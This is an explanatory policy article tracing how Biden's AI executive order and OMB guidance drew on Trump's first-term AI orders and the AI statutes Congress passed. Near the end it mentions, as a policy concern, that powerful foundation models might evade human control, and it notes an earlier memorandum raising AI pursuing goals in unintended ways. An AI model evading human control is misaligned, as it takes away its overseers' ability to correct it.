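# What Biden's AI policy took from Trump's first-term AI orders

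## What did Trump's two first-term AI orders require?

Donald Trump signed two executive orders on artificial intelligence (AI) in his first term as US president. Executive Order (EO) 13859, of 11 February 2019, created the American AI Initiative, a federal strategy for AI research, data, technical standards, regulation and training. EO 13960, of 3 December 2020, set rules for civilian agencies' own use of AI. Joe Biden, who took office seven weeks later, signed a much longer AI order, EO 14110, on 30 October 2023. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

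Biden's EO 14110 treated Trump's EO 13960 as still in force. It made each agency's new Chief AI Officer responsible for carrying out duties from section 8(c) of Trump's order, and it told the White House budget office to update or replace reporting guidance that began with section 5 of the same order (White House, 2023). This is at odds with the common description of EO 14110 as a break with Trump's approach, which Trump has encouraged. When he unveiled his AI Action Plan in July 2025, he contrasted his policy with that of "woke" Biden and his "crazy rules" (Whitford, 2025).

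The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Technology Policy* (2024) found "substantial and surprising overlap" between the Trump and Biden administrations on AI, alongside real differences over international cooperation and the reach of executive action. The connection is easy to miss. Harris and Jaikaran (2024), in *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*, gave two examples of the earlier work behind EO 14110, both from Biden's own term.

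### What a new president can undo

An executive order is a written directive from the president to federal agencies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Directives*, such directives stay in force when a new president takes office unless a president amends, repeals or replaces them. A successor can end an order with a signature, which is why the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders* describes these orders as powerful but potentially impermanent.

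An OMB memorandum is an instruction to agencies from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that turns orders and statutes into detailed requirements. It is about as easy to undo as an order. The Federation of American Scientists' *What Can President Trump "Undo"?, & More from CRS* quotes a 2016 analysis in which congressional researchers pointed out that a new president can immediately have agencies withdraw discretionary guidance from earlier administrations. Trump did something similar in January 2025, when he ordered OMB to revise two of Biden's AI memoranda, M-24-10 and M-24-18, according to MeriTalk's *White House Aims for AI Action Plan Within 6 Months*.

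Statutes are harder to undo than executive orders because no president can repeal or amend one alone. If a statute requires OMB to issue a memorandum, a new president can have the memorandum rewritten, but the requirement to issue one remains until Congress removes it. Congress passed three AI statutes between December 2020 and December 2022.

### EO 13859: research, data and skills

Section 1 of the White House's *Executive Order 13859* (2019) contains five principles. The United States must:

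- drive technological breakthroughs in AI;
- develop technical standards and lower the barriers to testing and deploying AI safely;
- train workers to build and use AI;
- foster public trust while protecting civil liberties, privacy and "American values";
- open foreign markets to American AI while keeping critical technology away from strategic competitors.

The six objectives in section 2 mostly give agencies tasks based on these principles. They cover research investment, access to federal data and computing, fewer barriers to the use of AI, technical standards that reduce vulnerability to attack and reflect federal priorities, training, and an action plan (possibly classified) to protect the American lead in AI. Trump assigned coordination to the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, an interagency body whose co-chairs decided which agencies had to act.

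On research, Trump instructed the heads of agencies that perform or fund it to "consider AI as an agency R&D priority", as appropriate to their missions, and to budget a suitable amount, but he gave no figure. He was firmer about reporting. Within 90 days of receiving its appropriation each year, an agency had to identify the programmes to which the AI priority applied, estimate the spending on each, and report to OMB and the president's science office. This was useful because, as Chris Cornillie, an analyst at Bloomberg Government, said in Axios' *On AI, Trump orders all hands on deck* (2019), most civilian agencies did not even mention AI in their 2019 budget requests, which made total federal AI spending hard to estimate.

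Section 5 required every agency to review its data and models for material that outside researchers could use, while protecting privacy and security. It gave OMB 90 days to ask the public which federal datasets needed better access or quality. It also required six agencies, including NASA and the Departments of Defense and Energy, to prioritize AI work on their high-performance computers where appropriate.

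The workforce provisions in section 7 gave AI priority within existing federal fellowship, scholarship and training programmes, from high school to early-career university faculty, with a preference for American citizens. According to The Washington Times (2019), Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, complained that the order treated AI's effect on workers "almost as an after-thought" and left retraining to existing programmes. He was right on the second point, since section 7 created no new programme.

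EO 13859 told agencies what to favour when they divided up their budgets, but it provided no new money. Trump made the whole order "subject to the availability of appropriations", and a senior official told Axios that funding was a matter for Congress. But William Carter of the Center for Strategic and International Studies pointed out in the same article that the White House can move existing money around. The Pentagon's research spending on AI had reached about $1.9 billion in 2019, while two Chinese cities alone had committed to spending about $15 billion each.

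### The standards plan and the memorandum to regulators

In section 6, Trump ordered two documents, each due within 180 days. Section 6(d) required a plan from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for how agencies would take part in writing technical standards for AI. Section 6(a) required guidance from OMB to agencies on regulating AI.

NIST submitted its plan on 9 August 2019, a day before the deadline. As the plan uses the term, a technical standard is a document that a recognised body approves by consensus and that contains rules, guidelines or characteristics for common use. In the United States, the private sector develops most such standards voluntarily, while federal agencies contribute expertise and adopt the results. The plan, *U.S. Leadership in AI* (2019), kept to that model. It identified nine areas in which AI needed standards: shared vocabulary, data and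 the representation of knowledge, networking, human interaction with AI systems, metrics, methods for testing performance, trustworthiness, safety, and risk management.

Standards for trustworthiness, which covers qualities such as accuracy, explainability, reliability and security, were the least developed. Standards bodies were only starting to consider them. The people NIST consulted agreed that AI standards should include societal and ethical considerations, but it was not clear how to include them or whether the science was ready. Timing was also a problem, because a premature standard can get in the way of a technology that is still changing, while a late one may never displace what dominant firms have already built.

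An agency could monitor a standards effort, participate in it, influence it or lead it. NIST recommended better coordination between agencies, research into measuring trustworthiness and managing risk, more partnerships with industry, and promoting American priorities abroad. Trump had asked which standards bodies agencies should join. NIST listed many in an appendix but deliberately gave none priority.

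OMB took far longer. Its director, Russell Vought, issued memorandum M-21-06 on 17 November 2020, nearly 21 months after the order (FedScoop, 2020). The memorandum, *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Vought, 2020), was addressed to all executive agencies, including the independent regulators, and covered only AI outside the federal government. Vought told agencies to avoid actions that "needlessly hamper AI innovation and growth" and to reject any precautionary approach that holds AI to "an impossibly high standard".

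Vought's ten principles for regulators were public trust in AI, public participation, scientific integrity and information quality, risk assessment and management, benefits and costs, flexibility, fairness and non-discrimination, disclosure and transparency, safety and security, and interagency coordination. Most of these restate ordinary federal practice, as he acknowledged. The principles on risk and costs are the most substantive. Under them, regulators should compare an AI system with whatever it would replace, and should not try to remove every foreseeable risk. If an AI application lowers a risk people would otherwise face, the rules should presumably permit it. Under the flexibility principle, regulators should set performance goals and leave the technical design to companies.

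Vought also told regulators to identify the problem first, then check whether existing law or private action already deals with it, and consider a new rule only after deciding that federal regulation is necessary. Instead of issuing a rule, a regulator can publish guidance for a sector, run pilot programmes with waivers from existing regulations, or rely on voluntary standards and frameworks. In some circumstances, it may also use its powers against inconsistent state laws that hinder a national market.

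Vought mostly urged restraint in the memorandum, but he left room for regulation. He accepted that AI can introduce bias that leads to discriminatory outcomes, that privacy may need regulatory protection, and that narrowly tailored rules could help American firms compete. In an appendix, he raised the possibility that an AI system might pursue its goals in ways people did not intend. Agencies with regulatory powers had to send OMB their plans for complying with the memorandum, including any statutory authority they held over AI and any rules they were considering. The plans were due on 17 May 2021, four months into Biden's term.

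### EO 13960: the government's own AI

Sixteen days after M-21-06, Trump turned to the subject that Vought had left out. The nine principles in section 3 of the White House's *Executive Order 13960* (2020) apply when civilian agencies design, develop, acquire or use AI. That AI must be:

- **lawful and respectful of the nation's values**, which includes compliance with privacy, civil rights and civil liberties law;
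- **purposeful and performance-driven**, with benefits that significantly outweigh the risks;
- **accurate, reliable and effective**, in uses that match its training;
- **safe, secure and resilient**, including against deliberate manipulation;
- **understandable** to experts, users and others, as appropriate;
- **responsible and traceable**, with clear human roles and good documentation;
- **regularly monitored**, with some means of switching it off;
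- **transparent** to Congress and the public, as far as practicable;
- **accountable**, with audits of the safeguards and training for staff.

Section 5 gave these principles some force by requiring each agency to inventory its AI use cases every year. The inventory had to cover current and planned uses, except classified and sensitive ones. The Chief Information Officers Council, which brings together agencies' technology heads, had 60 days to settle a format, and agencies then had 180 days to compile their first inventories. Each agency had to share its inventory with other agencies within 60 days of finishing it and publish it within 120, as far as law and practicality allowed.

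As part of the inventory process, agencies also had to review the AI they already operated for conflicts with the order. Within 120 days of completing the inventory, they needed plans to either fix or retire each application that didn't comply. The order set a softer standard for carrying out those plans, which agencies "shall strive" to do within 180 days, using existing resources.

Section 8(c) gave each agency 30 days to name at least one "responsible official" to coordinate work on the principles. That official also had to approve the agency's plans to fix or retire AI applications. Trump didn't specify a rank, staff or budget for the post. OMB had 180 days to publish a roadmap of the guidance it planned to write.

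Agencies had to name their officials by 2 January 2021, while Trump was still president. The deadlines for the inventory format (1 February) and OMB's roadmap (1 June) came after Biden took office, so most of the work fell to his administration.

EO 13960 also covered less than the words "the Federal Government" in its title suggest. Trump excluded the Department of Defense, agencies and units wholly within the intelligence community, and AI in any agency's national security systems. The defence and intelligence communities had adopted their own AI ethics principles earlier in 2020. He also excluded AI research and development and AI inside common commercial products such as word processors. The order did not cover independent regulators, although M-21-06 did. Civilian law enforcement had no general exemption, but agencies could withhold sensitive law enforcement information from the public.

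### Trust, rights and private developers

Federal AI policy included language about rights before Biden's order. EO 13859's fourth principle covers public trust, civil liberties and privacy, and its instructions for OMB's memorandum also call for protecting civil liberties. EO 13960 adds civil rights in its opening section, its policy statement and the first of its nine principles. The Trump White House's public summary of that order, *Promoting the Use of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in Government*, also refers to civil rights.

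The wording mostly refers agencies back to laws that already bound them. Neither order contains a test for discrimination, and both end with a standard clause stating that they create no right anyone can enforce in court.

Trump placed no duties on private AI developers in either order. The regulatory guidance issued in his first term binds regulators, and much of it gives them reasons to refrain from regulating, although the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies* (2025) describes it as the world's first "to govern AI development in the private sector". EO 13960 affects companies only when they build or sell AI for an agency, and even then the duty falls on the agency. Biden's EO 14110, by contrast, directly required companies developing certain powerful models to report to the government on their training and testing, as Harris and Jaikaran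 describe.

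## What did Congress put into law, and how did both administrations use it?

Congress enacted the National AI Initiative Act, the longest of the three AI statutes, over Trump's veto on 1 January 2021. It covers research, technical standards and expert advice. The other two cover agencies' own use of AI. Trump signed the AI in Government Act on 27 December 2020, and Biden signed the Advancing American AI Act on 23 December 2022.

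### How the National AI Initiative Act passed

Congress put the Act into its annual defence bill, as Division E of Public Law 116-283. Trump vetoed the bill on 23 December 2020, without mentioning AI in his message to the House (Congressional Record, 2020). His main complaint was that Congress had failed to repeal Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. He also objected to renaming military bases, to limits on using military construction money in an emergency, to restrictions on bringing troops home from Afghanistan, Germany and South Korea, and to an amendment that he thought would slow the spread of 5G.

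The House overrode the veto on 28 December by 322 votes to 87 (Inside Global Tech, *AI Update*, 2021). The Senate followed on 1 January by 81 to 13 (Congressional Record, 2021).

Trump therefore never signed the Act, but nothing in his veto suggests that he opposed it, and his White House soon claimed credit for it. Congress drafted the Act. The U.S. House of Representatives' *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020* (2020), an earlier bill with the same name, dates from 12 March 2020, thirteen months after EO 13859. Inside Global Tech traces the final text to that bill and a Senate bill.

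### What the Act set up

Most of the Act is in the U.S. Code under *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2020). It requires the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), the president's science office, to have a National AI Initiative Office. This small coordinating office is the government's point of contact on AI and supports two committees, one of officials and one of outside experts.

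The interagency committee coordinates federal AI research and training. OSTP's director co-chairs it with a representative of the Department of Commerce, the National Science Foundation (NSF) or the Department of Energy, which rotate yearly. The committee had two years to write a strategic plan and must update it at least every three years. It also proposes a joint AI research budget each year and reports to Congress on spending.

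The Secretary of Commerce appoints the outside experts to the National AI Advisory Committee. Congress gave the committee thirteen topics, including American competitiveness, the effect of AI on jobs, legal accountability and progress toward artificial general intelligence. A subcommittee advises on law enforcement, including bias in facial recognition and whether its use needs more controls.

Congress also wanted a plan for a National AI Research Resource, a shared system that would give researchers and students computing power and datasets they could not otherwise afford. A task force of twelve, four each from government, universities and private organisations, had to work out whether the system was feasible and how to run it. NSF and other agencies can also fund a network of AI research institutes through renewable five-year awards.

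NIST's mandate is in a different part of the U.S. Code. Congress gave NIST two years to work with industry and other agencies to develop a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. It wanted common definitions of properties such as safety, fairness and explainability, along with methods for assessing and reducing risk. It barred NIST from requiring particular products. Congress also authorised about $391 million for NIST's AI work from 2021 to 2025. This only set a ceiling, and Congress still had to appropriate the money separately.

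The Initiative itself ends ten years after the Act became law, on 1 January 2031. NIST's mandate has no such end date.

### Did the Act codify EO 13859?

In January 2021, when OSTP opened the new office, the Trump White House announced that Congress had "codified into law and expanded" many existing AI policies. It said five lines of effort from EO 13859 were now law: research investment, data and computing, technical standards, the workforce, and work with allies.

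All five items on the January 2021 list are in the Act, but the list left out EO 13859's sections on regulation and on protecting American technology from rivals.

| Subject | EO 13859 | National AI Initiative Act |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination | Select Committee on AI | Interagency committee and a White House office |
| Research spending | Agencies give AI priority and report spending to OMB and OSTP | Joint budget proposal each year and a spending report to Congress |
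| Data and computing | Agencies review their data; six give AI priority on their supercomputers | Task force plans a shared research resource |
| Standards | NIST plans federal participation in standards work | NIST also develops a risk management framework |
| Training | Priority within existing programmes | NSF grants for AI education, from school to graduate study |
| Regulation of private AI | OMB guidance to regulators | No guidance to regulators; the advisory committee may give advice on oversight |
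| Protection from foreign rivals | Action plan, possibly classified | No equivalent plan |
| Outside experts | No standing body | National AI Advisory Committee |

Congress wrote the research provisions of EO 13859 into law and made them considerably stronger. For example, a new president could have ended the order's spending reports, but the Act requires a report to Congress. Congress did not adopt Trump's instructions on regulation, the part of the order furthest from Biden's later policy, so it is misleading to say that it codified the order as a whole.

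The White House also overstated how firmly Congress had written some of its arrangements into law. It announced that the Select Committee, created in 2018, would become permanent as the Act's interagency committee. But the Act names no specific committee and lets OSTP's director "establish or designate" one, and the Initiative itself expires in 2031.

The Act did not replace the order either. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, still used both EO 13859 and the Act to compile the AI requirements for agencies in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

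Congress defined AI better than the order had. EO 13859 defines "artificial intelligence" as "the full extent of Federal investments in AI", which is circular and describes a budget category. The Act defines it as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans set. The notes to the U.S. Code's *Definitions* show that Biden used the Act's definition in EO 14110 and Trump used it in EO 14179, his AI order of January 2025.

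### What each administration did with it

OSTP opened the National AI Initiative Office less than three weeks before Trump left office, so nearly all the work under the Act fell to Biden. Lynne Parker, a computer scientist who did some of that work, had worked for both presidents. She joined OSTP in August 2018, served as its assistant director for AI, and became deputy US chief technology officer in November 2019. She helped set up the new office and was still its director in November 2021, when *White House A.I. director says U.S. should model Europe’s approach to regulation* (Reilly, 2021) profiled her. If the headline is a fair summary, her views on regulation had little in common with the memorandum Vought had issued a year earlier.

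Parker left in August 2022, according to FedScoop's *White House Deputy CTO and National AI Director Lynne Parker to step* (2022). She returned to OSTP in January 2025 as principal deputy director to help Trump's second administration get started. MeriTalk's *Lynne Parker Departs White House OSTP* reported her second departure shortly after the release of Trump's AI Action Plan that July. Her career shows that Biden kept the Trump-era leadership of the office for a year and a half, though one official's career is weak evidence that two presidents had the same policy.

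The advisory committee's first report was due by 1 January 2022, but Biden's Commerce Department did not announce the committee's 27 members until that spring (ExecutiveGov, 2022). The department added four more members in September 2024, on three-year terms (ExecutiveGov, *Commerce Department Names New National AI Advisory Committee Members*, 2024). On 28 January 2025, eight days after Trump returned to office, the committee approved a draft report to the new administration with recommendations in ten areas of AI policy, according to Akin Gump's *NIST NAIAC Issues Draft Recommendations on AI Policy Issues* (2025).

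The committee has since survived, at least formally, probably because Congress required it. The Commerce Department ended fourteen of its discretionary advisory committees in February 2025, but its *Federal Advisory Committees* still includes the AI committee and does not mark it as terminated. A 2025 copy of NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)* showed no scheduled meetings.

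The Biden administration launched the research resource task force in June 2021. The task force delivered its final report in January 2023 and then dissolved, as the Act required. NSF opened a pilot version of the resource in 2024, and the second Trump administration has kept it going. After the AI Action Plan came out, NSF announced an operations centre to expand on the pilot, according to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America’s AI Action Plan* (2026). A bill to establish the full resource in law passed the committee in 2024, and its sponsors reintroduced it in 2025. In 2025, GAO also still listed funding the network of institutes, which NSF and the White House had first announced in 2020, among NSF's current legal requirements.

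NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework on 26 January 2023, about two years after the Act became law. The framework sets out four functions for organisations that build or use AI. "Govern" covers setting policies and assigning responsibility. "Map" means working out where and how people will use a system, and whom it could harm. "Measure" means testing and tracking those risks, and "manage" means deciding which to address first and how. The framework is voluntary, so organisations can apply all, some or none of it.

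The framework has a stronger claim to bipartisan origins than most of Biden's AI policy. In the 2019 plan that Trump ordered, NIST recommended research on managing AI risk. Congress then required a framework, and NIST finished it under Biden. Trump's AI Action Plan recommends removing the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, according to the House Science Committee. That revision would still leave a framework in place. In May 2026, members of both parties introduced a House bill that would require federal agencies to use it, according to FedScoop's *Federal agencies would use NIST’s AI guidelines under bipartisan House bill*.

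In September 2025, GAO listed the coordinating office and the interagency committee among ten bodies with a role in federal AI. The list is better evidence of their legal standing than of their activity, because GAO worked mainly from laws, orders and charters, and OSTP sent written comments but declined to meet GAO's auditors. In January 2026, the House Science Committee was considering legislation to renew the Act.

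### Roots older than Trump

If Biden's research policy resembles Trump's, both may simply have inherited it from Barack Obama. There is a good deal to this objection. The Obama administration published the first federal AI research plan in October 2016. It had seven strategies:

- long-term research investment;
- collaboration between people and AI;
- ethical, legal and social questions;
- safety and security;
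- shared datasets and testing environments;
- standards and benchmarks;
- the research workforce.

The Trump administration's June 2019 update to the National AI R&D Strategic Plan kept all seven strategies from the 2016 plan and added one on partnerships with the private sector. Biden's May 2023 update kept those eight and added one on international cooperation.

In January 2021, the White House took credit for starting regular updates to the plan in 2019 but did not mention that the plan dated from 2016. The Subcommittee on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence, which carries out the Select Committee's work, also dates from May 2016, according to GAO. Parker was at NSF in 2015 and 2016, and Federal News Network credits her with leading work on both the first plan and its updates.

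The Trump administration continued the cycle in April 2025, when NSF asked the public for ideas for a new plan. The Act's three-year rule made that plan due by May 2026.

This weakens the case that Biden took his research policy from EO 13859. Trump gave AI research a higher priority and a reporting system, but the agenda was largely Obama's. The objection applies much less to EO 13960, because the 2016 plan was about what research to fund, not how agencies should manage their own use of AI.

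### Two statutes on the government's own AI

Trump signed the AI in Government Act, part of a large spending law, 24 days after he issued EO 13960. The act gave OMB 270 days, until 23 September 2021, to send agencies a memorandum on buying and using AI. OMB had to explain which officials were responsible for AI, suggest ways to remove barriers to its use, and identify best practices for finding and reducing "any discriminatory impact or bias" against legally protected groups. The act goes further than EO 13960, which has no test for discrimination. Biden's OMB later wrote guidance on algorithmic discrimination, a subject that the law Trump signed had assigned to it.

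Agencies then had 180 days to publish either a plan for following the memorandum or a statement that they did not use AI and did not expect to. OMB must update the memorandum every two years for ten years. The Act also created a five-year AI Center of Excellence at the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing and property agency. It also required the federal personnel office to create or update a job category for AI specialists.

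Biden's OMB issued the guidance in March 2024, about two and a half years after the deadline. Agencies could not write their plans without it, and in December 2023 GAO had recommended that OMB issue it. Trump's OMB could replace that memorandum, as it did in April 2025, but the Act required it to keep one in place.

The Advancing American AI Act, which became law as part of another defence bill, cited EO 13960 by number. When OMB wrote its overdue guidance, it had to "consider" the order's principles, along with the recommendations of the National Security Commission on AI and the views of experts on privacy, civil rights and technology. OMB could have considered the principles and rejected them, but a Congress in which Democrats controlled both chambers had told a Democratic administration to use a Trump order as one of its starting points.

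The provision on inventories is much firmer. Within 60 days, OMB had to require each agency to keep an inventory of its current and planned uses of AI, share it with other agencies and make it public, with protections for sensitive information. This closely follows section 5 of EO 13960, including the exclusion for common commercial products. Unlike the order, the Act covers independent regulators, although its inventory requirement exempts the Department of Defense.

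The Act omits Trump's requirement that agencies fix or retire AI that conflicts with the principles. It adds a requirement that OMB find a way, within a year, to ensure that agencies' AI contracts protect privacy and civil rights, settle who owns the data, and guard against tampering.

The inventory requirement also expires, unlike EO 13960. OMB must enforce it for five years, until early 2028 at the latest. Unless Congress renews it, the legal duty to publish inventories will then come only from Trump's order.

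## Which parts of the Trump orders did Biden keep, strengthen or pass over?

Biden revoked neither of Trump's AI orders. He cited EO 13960 twice in EO 14110 and expanded its requirements for agency officials and inventories. But he did not mention EO 13859, and his administration largely passed over the guidance to regulators issued under it.

To say that Biden "built on" a Trump provision can mean that:

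- he left it in force, which took no decision on his part;
- he cited it as operative, by giving someone a duty that depends on it;
- he replaced it with a stronger requirement for the same purpose;
- he made policy on the same subject, with no link to Trump's text.

More than one of these can apply to the same provision.

| Trump-era provision | What Biden's administration did | Relation |
|---|---|---|
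| Responsible official (EO 13960, section 8(c)) | Gave the duties to Chief AI Officers, with more authority | Cited as operative; strengthened |
| AI inventories (EO 13960, section 5) | Replaced the reporting guidance and added risks | Cited as operative; guidance replaced by something stronger |
| Nine principles (EO 13960, section 3) | Set binding minimum practices drawn from other sources | Left in force; stronger rules on the same subject |
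| Research, data, standards and training (EO 13859) | Made its own policies without citing the order | Left in force; same subject |
| Guidance to regulators (M-21-06) | Apparently neither rescinded nor enforced it | Left in force but passed over |

### From responsible official to Chief AI Officer

Agencies were still carrying out EO 13960 well into Biden's term. Lage, Pruitt and Arnold found in *Who Followed the Blueprint?* (2024) that the Treasury Department appointed its responsible official in December 2022 as part of a plan to comply with the order. The appointment was almost two years late and came ten months before Biden signed EO 14110.

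In section 10.1(b)(i) of the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), Biden told OMB to have each agency designate a Chief AI Officer. The officer would coordinate the agency's use of AI, promote innovation, manage risks and carry out the responsibilities in section 8(c) of Trump's order. The officer would also have duties from EO 14091, Biden's February 2023 order on racial equity.

Biden's budget director, Shalanda Young, set out the details in M-24-10, OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, issued on 28 March 2024. She gave Chief AI Officers 21 further responsibilities, from advising the head of the agency to making sure that the agency did not use AI that broke the rules. Unlike Trump, she required large agencies to fill the post at senior executive level and to set up an AI governance board, with the deputy secretary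 as chair and the Chief AI Officer as vice-chair.

An agency could still give the title to an existing official, such as its chief information officer, if that person had significant expertise in AI. Some commenters on the draft wanted this arrangement to be temporary. OMB kept the option, explaining in its reply to the comments, *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), that agencies varied widely in size, budget and expertise.

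The title of Chief AI Officer predates Biden's presidency. The Department of Health and Human Services created an office for that position in December 2020, according to Lage and colleagues.

### Inventories that report risks

In section 10.1(e) of his order, Biden told OMB to issue yearly instructions for the inventories and to "update or replace" the guidance that began with section 5 of EO 13960. He did not change section 5 itself. He cited the Advancing American AI Act as the legal basis for the instructions and asked OMB to expand what agencies reported about managing risks.

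M-24-10 required agencies to identify which of their AI uses affected people's rights or safety, starting with the 2024 inventory. For each one, they had to report the risks, including the risk of unfair outcomes, and how they were managing those risks. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) notes that earlier inventories contained no information about risks. OMB also required yearly totals for uses that agencies did not have to list individually, such as those in the Department of Defense.

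The inventories are the clearest case of Biden strengthening a Trump policy. Congress had already required them by law before Biden issued EO 14110, so his decision to expand them is better evidence of his own policy than his decision to keep them.

### From principles to minimum practices

Trump's nine principles described what agencies' AI should be like, while Biden's minimum practices set out steps for agencies to take before and while using it. M-24-10 applies these practices to two overlapping categories of AI. "Safety-impacting" AI can significantly affect human life, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets. "Rights-impacting" AI is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect someone's civil rights, equal opportunities or access to important services.

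For AI in either category, an agency had to:

- assess its purpose, expected benefits, risks and data;
- test it in realistic conditions;
- have someone who did not help develop it review the results;
- monitor it, repeat the risk review at least once a year and deal with new risks;
- train its operators and decide where a human must step in;
- tell the public about it in plain language.

Agencies using rights-impacting AI also had to check whether it performed significantly worse for some demographic groups, and whether it could use other information as a stand-in for a characteristic such as race. They had to consult affected communities, notify people about adverse decisions and, where practicable, offer human review and a way to opt out. EO 13960 contains no comparable instructions.

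Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to adopt the practices or stop using the AI. OMB could grant a single extension of up to a year. A Chief AI Officer could also waive a practice if following it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations, but had to justify the waiver in writing and report it to OMB. After commenters objected that this gave the officers too much discretion, OMB required agencies to certify waivers annually and publish summaries of them. OMB refused to commit in advance to withholding budget approval from agencies that broke the rules.

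The duty to stop using non-compliant AI has a weaker precedent in EO 13960. In that order, Trump told agencies only to "strive" to carry out their plans for fixing or retiring such AI. Chief AI Officers took over approving those plans, along with the other duties in section 8(c).

The practices themselves came from elsewhere. In section 10.1(b)(iv), Biden listed several practices "derived from" two documents, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. The White House science office published the Blueprint in October 2022. It sets out five protections for the public:

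- safe and effective systems;
- protection against algorithmic discrimination;
- data privacy;
- notice and explanation;
- human alternatives to automated systems.

The Blueprint was not binding, and it had little visible effect on agencies at first. Lage and colleagues searched the public records of fifteen federal departments and found that only five mentioned the Blueprint by name. Twelve had done work that matched at least one of its principles, but often for other reasons, such as compliance with Trump's orders. The researchers did not interview officials, so they could have missed some of its influence. The Blueprint's practices became requirements only when Biden told OMB to include them in M-24-10.

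Friedler and Selbst trace the Blueprint to about a decade of work by civil rights groups, academics, journalists, companies and the Obama White House. They mention EO 13960 mainly as the origin of the inventories and as one of many sets of AI principles. Friedler helped write the Blueprint and contributed to M-24-10, so she had first-hand knowledge of the work but also a stake in how people remember it. But the text of EO 14110 supports her account of where the minimum practices came from.

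Some of the practices closely resemble Trump's principles. For example, Trump wanted the benefits of government AI to significantly outweigh its risks, and OMB told agencies not to use AI whose benefits did not "meaningfully outweigh" the risks. Monitoring, transparency and staff training also appear in both texts. But these similarities are weak evidence of borrowing because such ideas were common by then. Friedler and Selbst cite a 2019 review of 84 sets of AI principles, more than half of which included transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy.

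OMB's memorandum M-24-10 encouraged agencies to develop their own additional practices, consistent with the principles in Trump's EO 13960 and in two of Biden's orders. This is the memorandum's most direct use of Trump's principles, which Congress had told OMB to consider when writing the guidance.

### Definitions and legal authority

Trump and Biden used three definitions of AI. Trump's EO 13859 defines it circularly, as federal investments in AI. Trump's EO 13960 and Biden's M-24-10 both use the definition in section 238(g) of the 2019 defence act, which lists five overlapping kinds of AI, including systems that learn from data, systems that do tasks requiring human-like perception or planning, and techniques such as machine learning that approximate a cognitive task. Biden's EO 14110 uses the National AI Initiative Act's definition, which is based on whether a system produces predictions,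 recommendations or decisions.

In M-24-10, Biden's OMB used the same definition of AI as Trump's EO 13960, rather than the one in Biden's own EO 14110. One commenter complained that the definition was too narrow and inconsistent with EO 14110. OMB replied that it had used the definition in the AI in Government Act, the law that required it to write the guidance, and that act refers back to the 2019 defence act. The match with EO 13960 is therefore weak evidence of Trump's influence on M-24-10.

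OMB added that no system was too simple to count as AI, although it excluded software that only follows rules written by people. Including simple statistical models matters because they can inform important decisions. According to Friedler and Selbst, the Department of Veterans Affairs uses logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to sort patients by risk.

The statutes also made M-24-10 broader than EO 13960. The memo covered independent regulators, which both presidents had left out of their orders, and the Defense Department's AI outside national security systems. Intelligence agencies did not have to follow the minimum practices.

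Another commenter doubted that OMB had the statutory authority to make agencies stop using AI that broke the rules. OMB replied by citing the AI in Government Act, the Advancing American AI Act and its long-standing legal powers over federal information technology. It thus defended its strictest rule with authority from Congress and cited neither of Trump's orders. The omission does not show that OMB thought the orders unimportant, because an executive order cannot supply statutory authority.

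### EO 13859 and the guidance to regulators

Several parts of EO 14110 cover the same subjects as EO 13859. Biden ordered a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, at least four new AI research institutes and a programme to train 500 researchers by 2025. He also asked for a plan to promote AI standards abroad and suggested topics such as terminology, data, trustworthiness and risk management. The standards plan that NIST wrote for Trump in 2019 included all four, but Biden cited NIST's later framework and a newer national standards strategy instead.

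Trump wanted agencies to make more federal data available to AI researchers. Biden also supported public access, but he ordered agencies to check whether releasing data could help someone develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Biden may have had little reason to cite EO 13859 by then, as Congress had put its main research provisions into law. He could not have cited its approach to regulation without contradicting his own. Vought's memorandum M-21-06 urged regulators to avoid unnecessary rules and asked agencies for plans by May 2021, but most never produced one. Brookings' *The EU and U.S. diverge on AI regulation*, written before EO 14110, cites a December 2022 Stanford University report that found plans from only five of 41 major agencies. Only the Department of Health and Human Services had written a thorough plan, which identified twelve statutes giving the department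 authority over AI. The Department of Energy's *M-21-06* (August 2021) said in one sentence that the department had "no information" to provide.

These gaps do not prove that Biden's White House told agencies to ignore M-21-06, and his OMB does not appear to have formally rescinded it. But EO 14110 does not mention the memorandum, and M-24-10 excludes rules for AI outside the government. Brookings concluded that the White House had turned to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights instead of carrying EO 13859 further.

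Both administrations left most AI regulation to agencies that already oversaw particular industries. Vought had urged those agencies to show restraint by default, whereas Biden, in section 8 of EO 14110, encouraged independent regulators to consider using their "full range of authorities", including their power to make new rules, to protect consumers from fraud, discrimination and threats to privacy.

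### What had no precedent in Trump's AI orders

The biggest departure from Trump's orders was section 4.2 of Biden's order, which applied to private companies. Biden used the Defense Production Act, which gives presidents powers over industry for national defence, to require reports from developers of "dual-use foundation models". These are large, general-purpose AI models that could pose serious security risks, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks or evading human control.

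Developers had to tell the government about:

- their training plans and how they protected the process from attack;
- who owned and held the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output;
- the results of "red-team" tests, in which people deliberately look for dangerous flaws.

Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, the reporting requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Organisations with very large computing clusters also had to report the clusters' location and capacity. Biden did not require companies to get permission before training or releasing a model.

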